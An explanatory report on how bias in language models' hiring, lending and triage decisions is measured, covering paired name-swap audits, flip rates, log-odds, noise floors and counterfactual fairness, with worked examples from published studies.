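# Bias in high-stakes decisions made by language models from text: how it is measured, what reduces it and what that costs

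## How language models come to make decisions about people

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because language models can answer questions about a document, organizations have started to use them on documents about people, such as résumés, loan files and nurses' notes on patients arriving at an emergency department. Organizations use the answers to help decide who gets the interview, the loan or the next free bed.

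Bias in these decisions means a systematic difference in how people fare that is associated with a trait such as race, sex or age. This loose definition covers several quite different things. A *protected group* is a group of people who share a trait on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) lists the traits that American employment law covers: race, sex, colour, religion and national origin under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, age from 40 upward under a separate act, and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, sexual orientation and gender identity.

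### Four forms of decision

In the simplest arrangement, the model gives a one-word answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models a job posting and a candidate's profile, told each model to act as a hiring manager, and asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen, allowing only "yes" or "no". Such an answer is easy to act on and count, but it doesn't show how close the case was, so a candidate who barely passed looks the same as an outstanding one.

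A *score* keeps that information. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score at which the organization acts. Moving the threshold changes who gets help even if the model stays the same.

In a *ranking*, the model receives several people at once and puts them in order. An employer with five interview slots takes the top five. A person's place depends on who else is being ranked, so the same résumé can come second one week and ninth the next. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the applicants' apparent group.

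In the last form, the language model only converts the text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program, usually much smaller and trained on past cases, turns the numbers into a prediction. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents the second half of such a pipeline in real use, although the numbers there came from online games that applicants played, not from text. For each client, the vendor, pymetrics, trained a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). At least 50 of the client's current employees in the role served as examples of good applicants, and random profiles from the vendor's database served as the contrast. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the output was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend"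 for scores below it. An embedding could replace the game data without changes to the rest of the process.

### Where a person's group appears in the text

Here is an invented résumé for a bookkeeping job:

> Lakisha Robinson (she/her). Lincoln High School, 2001. BS in accounting, Howard University, 2005. Accounts clerk, 2005–2014; senior bookkeeper, 2014 to present. Treasurer, city softball league.

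And an invented triage note:

> 67-year-old Black woman. Daughter brought her in and interprets from Haitian Creole. Fell from a step stool this morning and hit her head. Did not pass out. Alert, walking, pain 4 out of 10. Takes warfarin.

The triage note states race, sex and age. The résumé gives only pronouns, but its other details make all three easy to infer. American readers will usually take the name for a Black woman's, and Howard is a historically Black university. The high-school date puts the applicant at about 43, and Bommasani and colleagues mention softball as an activity that carries a gender stereotype. A detail from which a person or a program can guess someone's group is called a *proxy*. In the triage note, Haitian Creole is a proxy for national origin.

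A label that states a person's race or sex may affect a model differently from a proxy such as a name. Developers train models to respond carefully when race or sex comes up, and Young and Matthews suggest that a stated label may trigger a guarded answer that a name alone would not.

Some of these details are also evidence. Experience as a treasurer is relevant to a bookkeeping job, whatever the organization. Age matters after a blow to the head because older people bleed inside the skull more easily. The mention of warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, should decide the triage case. INFORMS (2026), the operations-research society, describes a similar patient, who looks low-risk but may need a head scan at once, in its proposal for a language-model assistant for triage staff. Removing every detail that hints at a group would therefore remove some of the information the decision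 needs.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes when compared with the truth. In triage, if "urgent" is the positive decision, a *true positive* is an emergency that gets an urgent bed, and a *false positive* is a minor case that gets one. A *false negative* is an emergency left in the waiting room, and a *true negative* is a minor case that waits. The *base rate* is the share of people who actually have the condition in question.

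Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them are real emergencies, a base rate of 10%. A model scores each patient's urgency from 0 to 10. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Urgent bed if the score is | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| 4 or more | 95 | 5 | 270 | 630 |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more emergencies but gives urgent beds to 180 more people who do not need them, or 12 for each emergency. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unneeded bed. If it is *k* times worse, and a patient's chance of being an emergency is *p*, the urgent bed is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 12, the two choices are equally good when *p* is 1 in 13, which is the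 share of emergencies among the 195 patients who scored at least 4 but less than 7. Most people would put *k* well above 12 while beds are available. When the department is full, *k* falls because each false positive delays another patient.

The share of flagged patients who are emergencies also depends on the base rate. Suppose a clinic uses the lower threshold, only 10 in 1,000 of its patients are emergencies, and the model distinguishes emergencies from other patients just as well. The model still flags about 300 of the 1,000, but only about one in thirty of those flagged is an emergency.

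In hiring, a false positive takes up an hour of the employer's time for an interview. A false negative denies a good applicant the job and the employer a good worker, but the employer will probably never find out, because nobody records how well a rejected applicant would have done. The number of applications makes this worse. Bommasani and colleagues count an average of 2,404 per position, with 41.8% of applications not recommended, and think employers very likely reject these without further thought. An employer that considers only its own interests therefore has a strong reason to set a high threshold.

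### The human record

The people who now make these decisions are biased, and economists have measured that bias in hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each résumé a typically White or typically Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so the callback rate was about 50% higher for White names. Stronger résumés did not close this gap, since they raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

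The experiment assigned names to résumés at random, so the names caused the gap in callbacks. But it measured callbacks, not job offers, and it used distinctively Black names, which many Black Americans do not have.

Nearly two decades later, Kline and colleagues ran a much larger version, with more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate. (Gao and colleagues give the gap as 1.6 points, which is not the headline figure in the published article.) Employers also contacted applicants over 40 less often, by 0.6 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but some companies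 favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap of zero does not rule out substantial discrimination.

In medicine, the best-documented case is pain, which no instrument can measure and which clinicians must judge from what patients tell them. Young and Matthews review the evidence. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The women also waited longer. Emergency departments gave opioids to White patients more often than to others. These findings are observational, so differences in the patients' conditions may explain part of the gap, and Young and Matthews consider the evidence on sex less uniform than that on race. A study of White medical students and residents suggests one mechanism. Half of them believed at least some false claims about how Black and White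 bodies differ, and those who did gave lower pain ratings to a Black patient.

Language models learn from text, including medical text, produced by a society in which people make biased decisions. They could pick up those biases, though developers' later training may weaken or even overcorrect them. Past human decisions are a baseline for judging a model, but they don't reliably predict what any particular model will do.

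### Who uses such systems

Surveys that ask about AI by name find much lower use than the often-repeated figure that over 90% of American employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues cite that figure, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) repeats it for "AI screening tools". It comes from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, which predates ChatGPT, and it does not measure how many employers use language models. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 people in the field in December 2025. It found that 39% of their organizations, and 60% of the largest ones, used AI in human resources. Only 27% used it in recruiting, which included scheduling interviews and writing job advertisements. Screening software already carries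 legal risk. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of such software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

It is similarly unclear how many hospitals use language models to make decisions about patients. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, most often to predict risks for inpatients. Much of that is older statistical software. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, which includes language models, in their electronic record systems, but those tools may draft letters and play no part in sorting patients.

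NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* announced an AI triage tool for its patient app that will direct people to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. Pharmaphorum's *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App* puts the scale at about 200,000 patients in the first twelve months, with full rollout by April 2028. Nobody seems to have a count of the emergency departments that themselves use AI for triage or patient flow. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in January 2026 that the government did not know how many do (Parallel Parliament, *Accident and Emergency Departments*, 2026).

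### Three questions

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen résumés and rejects Lakisha Robinson. A critic who calls the system biased may mean that it would have accepted the same résumé with Emily Walsh's name at the top. A paired test checks whether the same person would get the same answer whatever their group, and it can start with two copies of one résumé that differ only in the name.

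The complaint may instead be that Black applicants as a group get fewer interviews, or that the system overlooks more of the good ones. Only data on many people can show whether groups fare the same, and they can fare differently even when swapping the name on an application changes nothing. The pymetrics games had no names in them, but Bommasani and colleagues still found positions for which the classifier recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-recommended group.

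The recorded decisions that a model learns from and is tested against may themselves be wrong. In the real prescriptions for emergency patients in Young and Matthews's review, women received fewer opioids than men with the same pain scores. A model that copied those decisions exactly would score as perfectly accurate when tested against them.

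## Changing only the person's group: the paired test

In a paired test of a résumé screener, an auditor submits Lakisha Robinson's résumé twice, once under her own name and once under the name Emily Walsh. Economists who study employers can't send the same employer identical résumés under different names, because that would reveal the experiment. Instead, they send different résumés and compare averages over thousands of applications. A language model processes each separate request without access to the others, so the second résumé can't reveal the test.

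### What the auditor changes

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the test a formal definition. Take a case *x*, such as a résumé, and a rule *T* for rewriting it. *T*(*x*, m) is the version that presents the applicant as a man, and *T*(*x*, f) the version that presents the applicant as a woman. The model, *h*, turns each version into a number, which can be a score or simply 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The model's bias is then

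> bias = average of *h*(*T*(*X*, m)) − *h*(*T*(*X*, f))

over all the cases *X*. A result of 0.05 on yes-or-no decisions means that the model accepts the male versions 5 percentage points more often. The same formula works for race or any other trait that a text can signal.

The result depends on *T*. Suppose the auditor changes only the name on a résumé, from Lakisha Robinson to Emily Walsh. The résumé still lists Howard, a historically Black university, so a model may still take the applicant for a Black woman, and the test would then understate the effect of race. The auditor could also replace Howard, but no other university is exactly equivalent, so a change in the answer might be due to the difference between the universities.

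Isley and colleagues faced this problem with real applications to a master's programme, which included essays and letters of recommendation. They had language models change pronouns, titles such as "Mrs.", family terms such as "daughter", occupations such as "waitress", and single-sex organizations such as fraternities. They replaced each name with that of a past applicant from the same country, so that the swap did not change the applicant's apparent nationality. An audit that changed only first names could find a different bias in the same model, and both results could be correct.

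### Measures built on the pairs

When the model answers yes or no, it can accept both versions, reject both, or accept only one. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model accepts only the White (or male) version, and *c* the number in which it accepts only the Black (or female) version.

The *gap in favourable decisions* is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer add equally to both groups' acceptance rates, so they cancel out. The *flip rate*, (*b* + *c*)/*N*, is the share of pairs in which the decision changes with the group. The *directional ratio*, *b*/*c*, compares the changes that hurt one group with those that hurt the other, and a ratio of 1 means no lean. If *R* is the directional ratio, then

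> gap = flip rate × (*R* − 1)/(*R* + 1)

so a model can have a high flip rate and no gap at all. If 100 pairs produce ten flips against women and ten against men, the gap is zero although 20 decisions changed. Some or all of those flips may be random, since models sometimes change their answers even when the input stays the same. They may also reflect real biases that cancel out, as with the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment, some of which favoured men and others women.

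Triage usually has five levels of urgency instead of a yes or no, and any change of level counts as a flip. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) defines the directional ratio as the number of flips that make the woman's case less urgent divided by the number that make the man's less urgent.

An auditor can sometimes see the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word, including "yes" and "no". These probabilities can reveal a preference too weak to change the decision. But subtracting one version's probability of "yes" from the other's is a poor way to measure that preference. If a model gives the White version a 95% chance of "yes", the Black version's chance can be at most 5 percentage points higher, no matter how strongly the model favours it. This is a *ceiling effect*. There is also a *floor effect*, because a probability already near zero can't fall much further.

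*Log-odds* avoid both. If the probability of a "yes" is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A difference of +1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so a 50% chance, with odds of 1, rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. A 95% chance rises only to 98%, and a 5% chance to about 12.5%.

However, log-odds can make a harmless difference look large. Raising the probability of a "yes" from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, although the model would say "yes" in practically every case either way. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly a person's group influences the model, while the gap is better for estimating how many people that influence affects.

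### Seventy invented decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used log-odds to audit Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model is now three years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later audits still draw on the method.

The researchers asked a language model for decisions that people might hand over to such a model, and it listed 96 topics, including mortgages, parole and figure skating judging. For each topic, the model wrote a short description of a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, followed by a yes-or-no question. "Yes" had to be the good outcome for that person, so that a higher chance of "yes" would mean better treatment. The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100,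 three genders and five racial groups, which makes 135 people per template and 9,450 prompts in total. In a second set of prompts, they replaced the stated race and gender with names such as Jalen Washington.

Each group's *discrimination score* was the difference between its log-odds of a "yes" and those of a 60-year-old white man. When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favoured women over men, non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. When names implied race and gender instead, the differences by race and gender were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in an emotional style increased the effects, and rewriting them as a formal list of facts reduced them, but neither changed their direction. Instructions not to discriminate also reduced the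 effects.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes, but tested neither. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralized from training meant to counter racism and sexism.

The result for age is hard to interpret because age is relevant to some of the 70 decisions. For example, giving a 100-year-old a lower chance of being approved for an organ transplant is not obviously discrimination. The descriptions were also a paragraph long, far shorter than most real applications.

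### Fourteen models screen the same applicants

The audit by Gao and colleagues is closer to ordinary hiring. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in their names, which came from the lists of distinctively Black and White names in the two field experiments on employers. The table gives the results for five of the fourteen models, with flip rates and ratios calculated from the published counts.

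| Model and release date | Share of "yes" answers | Only the White name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.15 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 0.67 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.96 | −0.14 |
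| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.55 | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | 0.57 | −1.60 |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 − 443 leaves 510 pairs, and 510 divided by 24,024 is 2.12%. To check whether chance could explain such a split, Gao and colleagues used *McNemar's test*, which ignores the 22,628 pairs in which both candidates got the same answer. If the name made no systematic difference, each of the remaining 1,396 pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split is from half and half:

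> (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the result would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty and 10.83 only one time in a thousand. GPT-5.4-mini scores 32²/1,775, or about 0.6. It changed its answer with the name more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but almost equally in both directions. Gemma-4-31B rarely changed its answer, but its changes went against the White name nearly twice as often as against the Black name. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis treating each advertisement as a single unit, and their conclusions held.

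Of the fourteen models tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and four showed no reliable gap. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast slightly favoured Black names, but their gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women and two had no measurable gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points in favour of women, but no reliable gap by race, so a model that shows no bias on one trait can still be biased on another.

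GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but it is larger in log-odds because the model accepted 91% of applicants, while those employers contacted only about a quarter. If 91% is the midpoint of the model's two acceptance rates, it rejected about 10.1% of Black names and 7.9% of White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by roughly a quarter. The difference in log-odds is about 0.26 for the model and 0.12 for the employers. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in points, 3.01 in the other direction, but its difference in log-odds was also about 0.12, less than half of GPT-3.5-turbo's. These figures are rough because they rest on overall rates and not on the probabilities for each case.

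Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models and think changes in developers' later training may explain it. The finding that recent models don't favour White names in this test is well supported, because it holds for thirteen models from eight developers. The evidence for a reversal is weaker, because it relies on a single model from before 2024. The audit did not test whether changes in training explain the result.

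Other research partly supports this. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in job candidates' résumés and interview transcripts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than White men, usually by a few percentage points. Comparing groups' selection rates, the usual method, had been too imprecise to support strong conclusions about the same question. A paired test is more precise because it removes differences in applicants' qualifications. However, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant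 after correction. Any general preference for minority names is probably small, and some models don't have one.

### One patient in 32 versions

In medicine, Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the largest audit of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The clinical details of each case stayed the same while the patient's stated race, gender, sexuality, income or housing changed.

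The researchers also included a version of each case with no such details and asked physicians what care was appropriate. These two comparisons help show whether one person is getting too much care or the other too little, because a pair alone shows only that the model treats them differently. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that, compared with both baselines, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. Patients labelled as having a high income got more CT and MRI scans, while those with low or middle incomes often got only basic tests or none.

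In hiring it is clear which answer the applicant wants, but in medicine it is often unclear which answer is better for the patient. Although faster care is usually welcome, an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, and a needless psychiatric assessment may distract the doctor from a physical illness. An auditor who counted every extra intervention as a benefit would conclude that the models favoured Black and homeless patients. Someone therefore has to decide which outcome is better for each kind of case before calculating a gap.

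Using many versions of each case also lets researchers study combinations of traits. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, made 12 versions of each emergency patient, combining two sexes with six racial groups, and had several models assign triage levels. Differences by sex were larger in some racial groups than in others, so a test that swapped sex only in White patients could have missed the larger ones.

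### If the person had really belonged to another group

Researchers often call a paired test a test of "counterfactual fairness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term with a more demanding definition, under which a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the consequences that would have followed. If Lakisha Robinson had been White, she might have had a different name, gone to another university and, if employers in her city favoured White applicants, got a better first job. A paired test keeps her university and jobs the same.

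To work out what would have changed, Kusner and colleagues need a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on others and on background factors that nobody observes. The calculation has three steps. Infer the person's background factors from the known facts, change the person's group in the equations, and then recalculate everything that depends on the group, including the decision. Let *A* be the protected trait, *X* the other known details and *Ŷ*(*a*) the decision that results when the equations set the trait to *a*. Fairness to a person with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a* requires that

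> P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible decision *y* and every other value *a*′ of the trait.

An example from their paper shows how this differs from a paired test. A car insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more. It can't observe aggression, but aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, though they are no more aggressive than anyone else. In invented numbers, let *U* be a driver's aggression, *A* be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and *X* = *U* + *A* be the driver's preference for red cars. A member of the group with *X* = 3 has *U* = 2, so the same driver would have had *X* = 2 outside the group.

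If the insurer bases its price on *X* alone, the driver pays for 3 units of risk but would have paid for 2 as a member of another group, so the price is counterfactually unfair. If the insurer uses *X* − *A* instead, which takes the driver's race into account, the driver pays for 2 units either way, so the price is fair in Kusner and colleagues' sense. A paired test changes the race on the form but leaves the taste for red cars at 3. The price based on *X* then stays at 3 and passes, while the price based on *X* − *A* rises from 2 to 3 and fails. The paired test therefore gives the opposite result to counterfactual fairness for both pricing rules.

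The simplest way to meet their definition is to use only facts that the protected trait does not influence, but a résumé contains few of those. Even a perfectly accurate prediction may not meet the definition. If racial prejudice among employers leaves some people without work, and those people then default on their loans, a lender that correctly predicts the defaults still bases its decision on a consequence of race.

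The practical objection is that nobody knows the right equations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Those choices are easy for the invented insurer, but no data can show which university Lakisha Robinson would have attended if she had been White.

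Researchers also dispute what the definition adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) presents a proof that counterfactual fairness implies *demographic parity*, the much simpler requirement that groups have equal selection rates. It also shows that a small modification makes any rule with equal rates counterfactually fair. In the insurance example, basing prices on *X* − *A* does make the two groups pay the same on average. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

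Passing a paired test therefore doesn't show that a model is counterfactually fair. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of hiring, lending and triage, states this limit explicitly. It changes a name, which is a surface sign of a person's group, and doesn't claim to show counterfactual fairness. *EQUITRIAGE*, by contrast, cites Kusner and colleagues for its framework, although its pairs differ only in the patient's name and stated gender.

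### Names that also signal class

Morla and colleagues note that names differ in their associations with social class and in how familiar they are, as well as in the race they suggest, and that no audit based on names can fully separate these. When they checked which race and class models associated with the names they used, the two were correlated. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that Hispanic names led models to describe people as poorer.

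Suppose a model rejects Lakisha Robinson because it takes her name as a sign of a poor family. She still loses the interview because of her name, and if the model draws the same conclusion from other distinctively Black names, the harm falls mostly on Black applicants. Whether the model reacted to race or class may not matter much for her complaint, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the model, because a correction aimed at race might leave a bias against poorer people in place.

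Auditors have tried two ways of separating the signals. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study in Chile, compared men's and women's names that carry no strong class signal, such as Rodrigo and Carla, and then combined both genders with high-status and low-status names. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models, stated each patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance separately. Five traits with two values each give 32 versions of a case, so the researchers could vary ethnicity while keeping income the same. But stating a trait is a different test from implying it, as Claude 2.0's weaker response to names suggests. Matching names by class can also hide part of the bias. If a model associates Black applicants with poverty, comparing only names that it associates equally with poverty leaves the effect of that association out of the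 measurement.

A test based on names also leaves out other signs of group membership, such as dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* found different gaps in hireability ratings when dialect replaced names, and suggests that developers' training may have corrected the most visible biases but not less obvious ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites separate work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. The preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' audit therefore doesn't show how the same models would treat a cover letter written in African American English.

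### When sex is medical evidence

A 25-year-old arrives feeling faint, with sudden pain low in the abdomen. In a woman, the cause could be an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill within hours, while in a man the same note points to other and often less urgent problems. A model that gives the woman a more urgent level is correct, but a paired test still records the difference as a flip.

Auditors can remove the obvious cases. Young and Matthews left 22 patients out of the pairs in *EQUITRIAGE* because their complaints, such as pregnancy or prostate problems, made a change of sex implausible. The audit of Chinese models used complaints that its researchers judged to have little or no connection with patients' backgrounds. But one of these was chest pain, and men and women of the same age differ in their risk of a heart attack.

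Lee and colleagues count any change in triage level as bias if the clinical details stay the same, because the triage guidelines contain no separate rules for men and women. They acknowledge, however, that sex can justify a different level. Their definition is a reasonable starting point for an audit, but it assumes that equal treatment is correct, and a clinician still has to judge which changes were mistakes. Omar and colleagues' comparison with physicians is one way to get that judgement, but it depends on the physicians' own judgements, which may be biased.

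## When a paired test misleads

Audits of similar models often disagree. Gao and colleagues found that seven of fourteen models favoured Black names when screening résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and triage and found no reliable preference in either direction. They also list earlier audits that, like Gao and colleagues', showed models one applicant at a time. Some found that models favoured women and minorities, while others found that models penalised minorities. Differences between the models explain part of this disagreement, but the tests also differ.

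### How often a model disagrees with itself

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. The *noise floor* is how often a model changes its answer when given the same input again.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often repeated runs of the same case lead to different decisions by a clinical agent, a language model that takes each patient through triage, tests, reassessment, prescribing and paperwork. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no actions. Comparing all 45 pairs of runs for each case and action gave 4,320 comparisons, and the action differed in 374 (8.7%). The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a judgement for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average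 rate, or floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends, so an auditor can't assume that a floor measured on one model applies to another.

Suppose an audit reports a flip rate of 10%. Let *p* be the chance that the model says "yes" to one version of a case and *q* the chance that it says "yes" to the other. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is that version's noise floor. One run of each version disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and this can be rewritten as

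> flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*p* − *q*)²

If the floor is 8.7%, the person's group accounts for only 1.3 points of the 10% flip rate. But this excess is the square of the typical shift in the chance of a "yes", so the shift itself is √0.013, or about 11 percentage points. If the floor is 2.5%, the typical shift is about 27 points. There could also be no shift, because Bellibatlu and colleagues' estimate of 8.7% has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 5.6% to 11.7%, so noise alone could produce a flip rate of 10%.

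A flip rate no higher than the floor doesn't show that a model is fair, either. A model might accept a borderline applicant 50% of the time as Emily Walsh and 30% of the time as Lakisha Robinson. One run of each version would then disagree half the time, but so would two runs of Emily's version. An auditor who measured the floor only on Emily's version would find no excess, despite the 20-point difference in acceptance rates. The gap in favourable decisions avoids this problem because random flips go equally often in both directions, so they make the gap less precise but don't push it towards either group.

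*EQUITRIAGE*, the emergency-triage audit by Young and Matthews, found that changing the patient's gender changed the triage level in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues list it among the audits that don't report how often answers change through noise alone. The highest rate is hard to attribute to noise alone, but the lowest could easily be mostly noise. Getting similar averages when a large audit is repeated doesn't rule this out, because answers for individual patients can change while the averages stay the same. Omar and colleagues reran 100 of their emergency cases five times and found no significant differences between repetitions, but that result doesn't show that individual answers were stable.

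Auditors can reduce the noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. At temperature 0, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The fourth still varied, as did a model they reached over the internet, which gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed only 39% of the main model's noise floor. Both methods also change what the auditor is testing. If a name lowers the chance of a "yes" from 51% to 49%, a model at temperature 0 may always accept one applicant and reject the other, while the same model at normal settings would treat them almost the same.

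Another option is to give both versions the same *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices. This can make a model look fairer than it is if the floor comes from runs with different seeds. In Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment, stating a different race or sex changed the opioid decision of Google's gemma3 in 5.7% of pairs with the same seed, far below the floor of 17.9%, which came from runs with different seeds. When the paired versions also had different seeds, the rate was 19.3%.

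The difference between two runs is too small a baseline for judging the spread among more than two groups. Morla and colleagues presented each profile in *AgentFairBench* under six kinds of name and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they compared this spread with the difference between two runs and took the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually farther apart than two random numbers. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected ratio is about 2.25 even when a model ignores names. After correcting this and collecting 7,909 decisions from four models, they found a small effect in hiring, in which White men's names scored lowest.

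Even without randomness, a paired test can mislead if the two versions differ in more than the detail being tested. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one non-clinical detail, such as a lack of insurance, to notes on children in an emergency department. The triage level changed in 16.02% of cases for one model and 5.27% for a version they had trained further on triage cases. They turned off random word choice, but the original notes had no extra line, so some changes may be reactions to any added line, whatever it contained. Comparing "uninsured" directly with "commercially insured" would separate the effect of insurance status from the effect of adding a line.

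### Rating, deciding and ranking

Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench*, a 2026 audit of how models distribute charitable aid, suggested that the form of the question explains some contradictory results. Models rated minority claimants higher when they saw each appeal separately, but placed some of those groups lower when they compared several appeals.

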